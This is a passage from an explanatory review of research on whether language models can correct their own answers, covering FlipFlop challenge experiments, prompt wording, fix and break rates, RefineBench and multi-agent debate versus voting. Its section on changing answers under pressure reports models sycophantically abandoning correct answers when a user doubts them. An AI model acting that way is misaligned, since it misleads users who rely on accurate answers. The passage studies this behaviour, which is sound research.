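Training to reason may not account for all of the progress. Two 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, one trained to reason at length and one not, scored almost the same on arithmetic (76.4 and 76.0 per cent) but very differently on sorting words (50.8 and 2.8 per cent). The test is easier than self-critique in two ways. PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, so o3 was looking for another model's mistakes and did not share whatever misunderstanding had caused them. For most of the puzzles, 85 per cent of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, so a model that always reported an error would usually be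 right that there was one.

### Changing an answer under pressure

A request to review an answer can also suggest that the answer is wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of that suggestion in the FlipFlop experiment. A model answers a classification question, a simulated user challenges the answer whether or not it is right, and the model then confirms or changes it. The experiment included 67,640 conversations across ten models, seven tasks and five wordings of the challenge.

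In an experiment by Laban and colleagues, models changed 46 per cent of their answers when challenged, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. Asking "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model goes along with a user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. Some deference is reasonable, since the user may know something the model does not, so the experiment measures more than the ability to find errors.

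All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so they had some ability to detect errors, but it was too weak to make up for the pressure to change answers. GPT-4 changed 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. Because 88 per cent of its answers were right to begin with, it changed more right answers than wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

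### Does neutral wording fix the problem?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that Huang and colleagues had used biased prompts and, for some models, the wrong temperature. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with that answer, it noted that snakes also live elsewhere and switched to "tropical forest". When asked only to verify that the response was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

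Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and compared the original prompts with neutral ones, which avoid words such as "problem", "incorrect" and "improve". The table shows average accuracy over their six benchmarks, excluding GSM8K for Llama, which has no result there.

| Model | First answer | Revised, original prompts | Revised, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
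| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

With neutral wording, all four models gained between about 0.6 and 1.1 points. For every model except Mistral, this replaced a large loss. The case for zero temperature is weaker. In the review, the model gives a verdict on its first answer. If it gives the verdict "right" with probability a at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the probability is:

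p = a^(1/T) ÷ (a^(1/T) + (1 − a)^(1/T))

With a = 0.8, the probability rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 1 as the temperature nears zero. A low temperature therefore stops the model from randomly departing from its more probable verdict. This helps if that verdict is correct, but makes the model wrong every time if it isn't. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, and both still lost accuracy.

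The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because in both, a strong model given a mild prompt ends up within about a point of its initial score. The mildest prompt Huang and colleagues tried asked the model to verify its answer and explain. After two rounds with that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored half a point lower than it had with its first answers on both benchmarks.

It is also unclear whether the small gains come from finding mistakes. Liu and colleagues compare the review to chain-of-thought prompting, because both give the model more written reasoning to draw on. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35 per cent on CommonSenseQA when it answered without showing its working, and 75.92 per cent after a review in which it reasoned before reaching a verdict. Asking it to show its working in the first answer gave the same score as the review, with one call instead of three.

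Liu and colleagues found larger gains with the Qwen 2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 73.7 to 85.4 per cent. But its first answers on GSM8K scored only 74.5 per cent, compared with 85.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model. It would be odd for the larger model to be so much worse at grade-school arithmetic, so something else, perhaps the format of its answers, may have lowered its first score. The second pass could then have fixed that problem rather than the reasoning.

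In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and concluded that the bottleneck is generating feedback, meaning that models fail at detecting and locating their mistakes. They found no study showing prompted models correcting themselves in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as lists whose items a model can check one at a time, as in Chain-of-Verification.

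Kamoi and colleagues also ask whether the first answer was the best the model could have given with the same resources. If a system uses a search engine only when it revises, the revised answer will probably be better, but the model could have searched before it wrote the draft. This gain may still be useful, but it is not evidence that the model found its own mistake. Their survey cannot establish whether newer models can find their own mistakes without help, and unaided revision did help in an experiment from June 2026.

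### Newer models on open-ended problems

Most of this evidence comes from questions with one short answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions in law and the humanities. GPT-4.1 grades each response against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and a response passes only if it satisfies all of them. The 34 models tested had up to five turns, including the first answer, and could stop early.

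Without guidance, changes in pass rates from the first turn to the fifth ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished highest, at 31.3 per cent, and GPT-5 rose from 27.5 to 29.1. The strict scoring may hide some improvement, since a revision that supplies only two of three missing points still fails. Some subjects showed larger changes, such as law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

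When each new prompt listed the checklist items that the last response had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7 to 98.4 per cent, and several other models passed 90 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix a response but struggle to identify what needs fixing.

However, this guidance reveals part of the marking scheme. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then edited them, so an item may contain part of the answer. Even when it doesn't, it shows the model which points earn marks. A good essay can omit one of those points and still have no mistakes that its author could find by rereading it.

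An intermediate test helps separate these effects. The model received the complete checklist but had to work out which items its response had failed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, whole checklist | Fifth turn, failed items identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

Both models improved most when given the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 44.5 points from the checklist and another 18.9 from feedback on which items it had failed. With the checklist, it could find and fix many of its own omissions. RefineBench therefore shows that models struggle to infer unstated criteria, but not that they are unable to recognize their errors.

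Reasoning models also do much of their checking before they give a first answer. Von Recum and colleagues tested this checking by altering the reasoning of nine open models partway through. Some alterations added a faulty step written by a different model, and others added a false mathematical fact. The models nearly always recovered and reached the right answer, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". In this setting, they could detect, locate and repair an error without help, but the experiment used only problems that all nine models had already solved. A model's own mistakes often occur on problems it does not know how to solve.

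Models also seem to check their work less once they have a complete answer. In RefineBench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7 per cent fewer reasoning tokens in later turns than in the first, and it used phrases that signal self-correction much less often. By the third turn of one probability problem, it was mostly confirming that its earlier solution was consistent instead of trying another approach.

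### Faults that were not there

*RefineBench* shows how often revision succeeds but gives little detail on how it changes right answers to wrong ones. Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *MatSciBench*, using college-level materials science problems. They applied the three-call method to five models that were not trained to reason at length, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,025 problems without images.

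Revision spoiled 342 right answers and repaired 233 wrong ones, a net loss of 2.1 points. At the start, there were about twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so revision had more chances to spoil an answer than to repair one. Faulty detection caused more of the losses than faulty repair. In 69.6 per cent of the spoiled cases, the model reported an error in a correct solution and then changed it. Recalculation errors caused only 6.9 per cent of the losses, and needless changes to rounding or precision caused 8.7 per cent.

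Wrong answers stayed wrong for more varied reasons. In 56.1 per cent of these cases, the model repeated its answer, which usually suggests that it had not detected the error. In 9.8 per cent, the model identified the wrong problem in its review, so it failed to locate the error. In another 28.1 per cent, the model abandoned its first answer but replaced it with another wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a solution in this field can take nearly as much knowledge as solving the problem. The models did better with a tool that supplied new information. When they wrote Python code and used its output, four of the five improved on their ordinary scores. With self-correction, only Llama-4-Maverick improved, by 0.3 points.

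### Multiple-choice and open answers

The answer format also affects what revision does. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without answer options. The two question sets covered ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions. The models, mostly small ones, reviewed their earlier responses for up to five rounds.

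On open-ended questions, the models repaired many errors in the first round or two. But they kept revising, and later rounds spoiled more right answers as the responses drifted away from the question, so accuracy levelled off or fell. On multiple-choice questions, the models kept most of their right answers but also most of their wrong ones, so their main failure was not detecting a wrong first choice.

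The stability of the multiple-choice answers is surprising because Huang and colleagues saw their largest losses on multiple-choice questions. The two studies used different prompts as well as different models. Rahmani and colleagues asked the models to review the previous responses and give a final answer, without mentioning problems. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA halved when it was told to find problems with its answer, but stayed at about 76 per cent in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used neutral wording.

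## When does a round of revision raise accuracy?

In the materials science test, revision corrected roughly 14 per cent of the wrong answers and made only 10 per cent of the right ones wrong, but accuracy still fell because the models started with about twice as many right answers as wrong ones. To predict whether revision will help, we need the accuracy of the first answers as well as these two rates.

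### Fix rate and break rate

The fix rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that a round of revision makes right. The break rate, b, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the first answers have accuracy a, accuracy after one round is:

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that revision repairs. Accuracy rises only if (1 − a)r is greater than ab, or equivalently if:

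r ÷ b > a ÷ (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is 3 at 75 per cent accuracy and 19 at 95 per cent. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that a model with 95 per cent accuracy loses accuracy if revision breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it repairs every error.

A round of revision can raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong one's, even if it fixes wrong answers and breaks right ones at the same rates for both. Suppose it fixes 20 per cent of wrong answers and breaks 4 per cent of right ones on a test of 1,000 questions. A model that starts with 600 right answers gains 56, because revision fixes 80 answers and breaks 24. One that starts with 800 gains 8, and one that starts with 900 loses 16.

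The rates differ between models. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured them for 11 models by asking each question again after the model had answered. It calls r the critique score and 1 − b the confidence level. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counted the answers that 29 open models repaired and spoiled on tests that include BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The table compares each model's actual fix rate with the rate it needed to break even, calculated from the formula.

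| Model and benchmark | First accuracy | Break rate | Fix rate needed | Actual fix rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 8.3% | 20% | 44.9% | +7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 3.2% | 47% | 23.9% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 95.7% | 0.1% | 2% | 7.5% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 46% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 9% | 20.7% | +1.7 |

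When a model is already highly accurate, rarely breaking right answers (changing them to wrong ones) matters more than often fixing wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo broke a smaller share of its right answers than Llama 3 8B did, but it lost accuracy because it had almost 15 right answers for every wrong one. Qwen2.5-72B fixed few errors but gained slightly because it almost never broke a right answer. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), Self-Refine fixed 17.3 per cent of 393 wrong answers from four models. At that rate, a model with 95 per cent accuracy would lose accuracy if it broke more than 0.9 per cent of its right answers.

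It is hard to write a prompt that raises the fix rate and lowers the break rate. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to criticise its answers, its average fix rate on three benchmarks rose from 29.3 to 48.7 per cent, but its break rate rose from 9.1 to 32.2 per cent. A prompt that encouraged confidence cut the original break rate to 3.8 per cent but also halved the original fix rate, to 14.6 per cent. This trade-off helps explain why the wording of the prompt mattered so much in the dispute over whether models can correct themselves.

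To work out how often revision corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, researchers have to record what happened to each answer. Overall accuracy before and after revision is not enough. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. Reitich notes that it could have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17.

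### Repeated rounds

If both rates stay the same, each new accuracy depends only on the previous one:

aₜ₊₁ = r + (1 − r − b)aₜ

Accuracy stops changing when the repaired answers exactly balance the spoiled ones, which happens at:

a* = r ÷ (r + b)

Since a* satisfies the same equation, subtracting it from both sides gives:

aₜ₊₁ − a* = (1 − r − b)(aₜ − a*)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − r − b. With a fix rate r of 20 per cent and a break rate b of 4 per cent, the limit is 83.3 per cent and each round leaves 76 per cent of the distance. A model that starts at 60 per cent rises to 65.6 per cent after one round and 69.9 after two. A model that starts at 90 per cent falls to 88.4 and then 87.2. The limit is also the break-even point, above which revision lowers a model's accuracy.

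When oracle labels stop the loop, the break rate is zero, so the limit is 100 per cent for any fix rate above zero.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula and tested it in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of first answers with accuracies from 0 to 100 per cent, and its accuracy approached the same limit each time. When they asked "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, the limit was below the model's initial accuracy, so revision lowered accuracy towards that limit. They wrote that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because the limits were generally low.

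### Easy errors go first

Constant rates are a simplification, because some errors are easier to repair than others. For example, 100 wrong answers might include 50 slips, which each round repairs 60 per cent of the time, and 50 misunderstandings, which it never repairs. The first round repairs 30 errors, a fix rate of 30 per cent. Only 20 of the remaining 70 errors are slips, so the second round repairs 12, or 17 per cent. The third repairs about 5 of 58, or 8 per cent. About 53 errors remain after three rounds, compared with 34 if the fix rate had stayed at 30 per cent, and further rounds can never bring the number below 50. The break rate can also fall if revision first spoils the right answers that the model was least sure of.

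*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) uses a similar model for systems in which a checker that uses little compute determines which answers to pass on. Each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining errors that the checker can detect, but none of the errors it can't. *MarkovScale* (2026) keeps the two rates constant for repeated refinement, but describes this as a deliberate simplification.

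If revision fixes easy errors first, a stronger model should also have a lower fix rate, because it has already avoided the easy errors in its first answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found some evidence of this on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat, which answered 94 per cent correctly, repaired 16.7 per cent of its errors in one attempt, compared with 26.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29.1 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. Over three rounds, the two weaker models repaired more than 60 per cent of their errors, while DeepSeek-Chat repaired 20 per cent in the first round and made no further progress. It would have repaired about half if it had fixed 20 per cent of its remaining errors in each round.

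However, DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and the margin of error for its fix rate (6 to 35 per cent) includes the rates of both weaker models. The temperature was also zero, so a model that had judged a wrong answer right would tend to do so again. Yang and colleagues instead sampled answers at random and gave the model only its latest answer. In their tests, Llama 3 8B's rates hardly changed over the rounds, so the simple formula can work well in some conditions.

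The rates also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich measured them on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, in a test where one small model read another's solution before answering again. Rates pooled over all five levels predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points, but the error rose to 7.1 points when the new problems all came from one level. Rates measured on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

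### The generation–verification gap

A model must recognise its right answers to have a low break rate, and must recognise and repair its wrong ones to have a high fix rate. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured recognition without repair. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers kept those with high enough scores. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. The relative gap divides this gain by the room left for improvement on each question, so it is close to error reduction.

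Filtering is less demanding than revision. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability a, and its check accepts a share s of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is:

as ÷ (as + (1 − a)w)

This is higher than a whenever s is greater than w. A check only slightly better than chance therefore helps at any starting accuracy. Revision that starts at 95 per cent accuracy, however, raises it only if the fix rate is more than 19 times the break rate.

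Song and colleagues tested open models from several families that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On mathematics problems, almost no method of scoring answers helped the smallest models. With some scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, but the gap in percentage points did not. When they varied the two roles separately, a stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger answering model narrowed it because its errors were harder to detect. Upgrading a model that checks its own answers therefore has both effects.

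The gap was less than one percentage point on factual questions, even for a Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters. A model that can't answer a factual question correctly usually can't identify the correct answer either. Chain-of-Verification did catch some factual errors, but it had the model answer new questions instead of scoring its own answer. A task may also be easy to check in principle but too hard for a given model to check. Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid can be checked by following the rules, yet three smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing from filtering. The 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent.

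### A test on newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks that suit revision by testing five newer models on six benchmarks, at temperature zero and without outside feedback. The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a stronger Gemini model, which was Gemini 3 Pro in some tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in others because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro partway through.

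The six benchmarks were logic puzzles, BBEH, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. For BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, the model answered, criticised its answer and then revised it. For the puzzles and games, it criticised and revised its answer in one follow-up call. When the researchers pooled results across models, revision improved them significantly on every benchmark.

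The next table covers the BBEH questions with open answers, about 500 per model. The scores are ordinary accuracies, so the error-reduction formula applies. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies and the counts of repaired and spoiled answers.

| Model | First answer | Revised | Gain in points | Errors removed | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.04% | 25.67% | 8.6 | 10% | 15% | 24% |
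| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.75% | 31.92% | 3.2 | 4% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.34% | 46.99% | 11.7 | 18% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.20% | 43.40% | 5.2 | 8% | 24% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.88% | 82.30% | 1.4 | 7% | 9% | 0.5% |

Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy by six times as many percentage points as Gemini 3 Pro's, which fits Stav and colleagues' suggestion that revision may add less for stronger models. But most of the difference comes from Gemini 3 Pro having far fewer errors to remove. Revision removed similar shares of the two models' errors, about 10 per cent for Mistral Large and 7 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

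Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro gained for different reasons. Mistral Large changed almost a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones, but still gained because it had so few right answers to lose. With Mistral's rates of fixing and spoiling answers, Gemini 3 Pro would have lost about 17 points. Gemini gained because it almost never gave up a right answer, although it fixed the smallest share of its wrong answers of the five models. Gemini's rates are rough estimates, since they come from about ten fixed answers and two spoiled ones.

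Revision helped most on logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Each puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x14 or x19 must be true", and the model must find values that meet them all. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent, which cut its errors by 46 per cent, and the other four models cut theirs by 57 to 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro went from 97 to 100 per cent, correcting all seven of its errors on 234 puzzles without changing any right answers to wrong ones. No model changed more than about 6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

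Revision worked less well on multiple-choice BBEH questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent because it corrected 51 wrong answers but changed 53 right ones to wrong. Its fix rate of 20 per cent and break rate of 38 per cent were both higher than on the open questions. Some of its correct first answers may have been lucky guesses, which revision can easily overturn. Mistral Large also fell, from 27.75 to 26.5 per cent. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku's score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 after it changed 98.7 per cent of its clues.

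Zhang's broader test of open models gave more mixed results. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. It also produced some very large gains, but these are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent on GSM8K, yet the older Llama 3 8B had scored 71.0 per cent on its first answers in the 2024 test by Yang and colleagues. Something in Zhang's set-up, such as the format or the length allowed, probably held down the first answers, and the second call may have made up for it.

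### Are checkable tasks easier to revise?

Stav and colleagues used the 23 kinds of task in BBEH to test whether revision helps more when answers are easy to check. They had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate each kind of task from 1 to 100 for how easy it would be to verify an answer without looking anything up. They compared these ratings with the average gain from revision across the models tested. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation between the gain and how much reasoning a task requires was 0.54.

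Accuracy rose 10.1 points on counting objects, which had a rating of 70 for ease of checking, and fell 4.3 points on recommending films, which had a rating of 8. This fits the two rates, because a model that can check an answer is more likely both to keep a right answer and to notice a wrong one. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who owns what. Their rating was only 36 for ease of checking but 97 for reasoning, so the extra working in the second and third calls may have helped more than the check did.

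The correlation varied widely between models. It was significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.68), DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but not for Mistral Large (0.26) or Gemini 3 Pro (0.13). Gemini 3 Pro's gains were small, and each kind of task had only about 40 questions on average, so one or two answers could change the order of the tasks. The result is little help in deciding which tasks a strong model should revise.

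### A critique or just a second look?

Stav and colleagues compared two or three calls with one, but did not test other ways of using the same computation. The model might have done as well with a single longer call, or with a vote over several fresh attempts. Their results show that extra calls often help, but not that the critique was responsible.

Differences between the prompts make this harder to judge. On BBEH, the first prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format, while the revision prompt also told the model it could think step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from chain-of-thought prompting, as in the experiment where GPT-3.5 did as well by showing its working in its first answer. The step-by-step instruction would matter less for Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, which could explain part of the weaker models' larger gains. On the logic puzzles, only the second prompt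 told the model to check every condition one by one.

The comparison is fairer on Humanity's Last Exam, because both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five models scored higher after revision, but only the gains for DeepSeek V3.1 (13.5 to 20.0 per cent) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (16.5 to 23.5 per cent) were significant. DeepSeek also changed 63 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, which does not suggest that it could tell which answers were right. Random guessing among five options would score 20 per cent, so a model that had first picked tempting wrong answers could gain as much as DeepSeek did by choosing again at random.

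## Does debate between copies of a model beat a simple vote?

In a debate, each copy of a model reads the other copies' answers, so it may notice a mistake that it would miss in its own. Debate often beats a single answer, but it also produces several answers, which could be put to a vote without any discussion. In most comparisons, voting explains most of debate's gain, and on arithmetic voting can do much better than debate. In the best recent results for debate, it beats voting by one or two percentage points, mainly on broad exam questions.

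### How copies exchange answers

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for humans to oversee AI systems. Du and colleagues used it in 2023 to get better answers from ChatGPT. As in the gem problem, copies of the model first answer independently. They then read one another's answers and reasoning and update their own, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. The most common answer in the last round becomes the final answer.

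The main tests used three copies of the model and two rounds, including the round of first answers, so each debate took six calls. On 100 GSM8K problems, a single answer scored 77 per cent, a vote over three answers scored 81 and debate scored 85. On arithmetic expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, the same methods scored 67, 69 and 82. However, the vote used half as many calls as the debate, and debate's four-point lead over the vote on GSM8K is about as large as the margin of error for each score.

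In some cases every copy was wrong at first and the debate still reached the right answer, which a vote cannot do. Du and colleagues also noticed that the copies easily changed their answers to agree with each other. Prompts that made them less ready to do so led to longer debates and better final answers.

Liang and colleagues proposed a variant with opposed roles in the same year. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An affirmative copy (the "angel") and a negative copy (the "devil") present their answers to a judge, another call to the model, which makes the decision. The opposition is meant to stop the copies from settling too quickly on one answer.

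*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes mixture-of-agents, which replaces the discussion with layers of merging. In the first layer, several model calls answer independently. Each middle layer has the same number of calls, and each call reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a merged answer. A single call in the last layer merges these into the final answer. With four layers and five calls in each layer but the last, this takes 16 calls (5 × 3 + 1). Each call reads only the previous layer's answers, so the prompts don't keep growing as they do in a debate. The merging prompt also includes a warning that some of the answers may be wrong.

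### Why a vote beats one sample

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60 per cent of the time. A vote over five independent samples is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has probability:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, a vote over five samples raises accuracy to 68 per cent, and a vote over 25 raises it to 85. At 40 per cent, voting lowers accuracy instead, to 32 per cent with five samples and 15 per cent with 25.

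With enough samples, a vote almost always picks the right answer if the model gives that answer more often than any single wrong one, even if it does so less than half the time. For example, if the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent, a vote over five samples is right 51 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a general version of this result, in which the guarantee improves with the number of samples and with the right answer's lead over the most likely wrong one.

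As a vote includes more samples, its result on each question moves towards being always right or always wrong. Accuracy across a benchmark then levels off at the share of questions on which the answer the model gives most often is right. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), a Grok model's voting accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 57.8 per cent with two samples to 61.0 with six, and was 60.3 with nine. To beat a large vote, a debate has to change the most frequent answer from wrong to right on more questions than it changes from right to wrong.

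### Debate against plain sampling

Huang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with ChatGPT. Debate scored slightly higher than a vote over three answers, but clearly lower than a vote over as many answers as the debate produced. They argue that debate works by making the answers consistent and should not count as self-correction. Mirzaei found that voting also beat debate with a much smaller model when both methods generated the same number of tokens.

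Zhang, Cui and colleagues compared a single chain-of-thought answer with five debate methods, namely Du's, Liang's and the later Exchange-of-Thought, ChatEval and AgentVerse. They tested four models on nine benchmarks, for 36 settings in all, and allowed each method about six calls. The table gives the share of settings in which each debate method was significantly better or worse than the single answer.

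| Debate method | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 13.9% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | 0% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 5.6% | 36.1% | 58.3% |
| ChatEval | 11.1% | 61.1% | 27.8% |
| AgentVerse | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |

Earlier papers often compared debate with a prompt that asked for the answer directly. With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat this weaker baseline in 34 of 45 cases, so the earlier gains were real but came partly from the choice of baseline. AgentVerse had one large win over chain-of-thought, scoring 85.6 per cent against 78.1 per cent on HumanEval, but it also ran the code, which gave it external feedback.

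Some of the losses may come from the prompts rather than the discussion, because each debate method used the prompts in its original code. On MMLU, a single chain-of-thought answer from GPT-4o-mini scored 80.7 per cent, while Du and colleagues' method scored 74.7. Discussion alone probably would not cause a six-point drop.

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from that of debate more cleanly by having five copies of a model vote both before and after debating. They tested three communication patterns and three debate lengths. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, using the best of the nine debate settings for each model.

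| Model | One answer | Vote before debate | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

The vote won with only five calls, whereas two rounds of debate among five copies add ten more. However, Qwen's result depends heavily on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and the debate scored 76 after two rounds and 67 after three. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.2 per cent with the vote and 73.4 with the debate. Llama's vote stayed about two points ahead even without arithmetic.

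Debate can change the results on many questions and still have an average gain over voting near zero. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly, because the questions it lost offset most of those it won.

### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues offer a theory of why the wins and losses cancel. They model a copy's belief in the right answer during debate as a martingale, a quantity that moves at random but whose expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

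Their model treats each copy as an urn of balls. Suppose there are five copies, and each urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. A copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60 per cent of the time.

1. The five copies answer. On average, three are right and two are wrong.
2. Each copy reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball to its urn for each.
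3. The urn now holds ten balls. On average, six of them are for the right answer, so the expected chance of being right is still 60 per cent.

In general, if a copy believes the right answer with probability p, has S balls in its urn and reads N answers, its expected belief after a round is:

(Sp + Np) ÷ (S + N) = p

If four copies happen to be right in a round, the belief rises to 70 per cent, and if only two are right, it falls to 50. Over many debates, these rises and falls cancel out, so on average debate spoils as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones.

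In this model, debate makes the vote slightly less accurate, even though each copy stays as accurate as before. After a round, all five urns have the same contents, so the copies tend to be right or wrong together and a vote corrects fewer of their errors. In the example, the vote is right 68.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 66.7 per cent after one round.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the copies count one another's answers and ignore the reasons, so a sound proof has no more influence than a bad one that ends in a different answer. This leaves out the exchange of reasons, which is the main purpose of a debate. The theorem also assumes that the copies start with the same beliefs and all read one another. If each copy reads only its neighbours in a ring, the condition for the theorem can fail. If the copies start with different beliefs but all read one another,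 individual beliefs may drift, though the group's expected belief still does not change.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed mostly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts, though Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent. Flat accuracy would not prove that the copies ignored reasons, because gains from good arguments and losses from persuasive bad ones could cancel out.

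The theory suggests that debate would improve if right answers had more influence than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues used oracle labels to stop copies from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average accuracy rose above 82 per cent. Without labels, they used the majority answer as a stand-in for the right one. In one version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round average from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still just below the original vote's 76.9 per cent.

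### Conformity among copies

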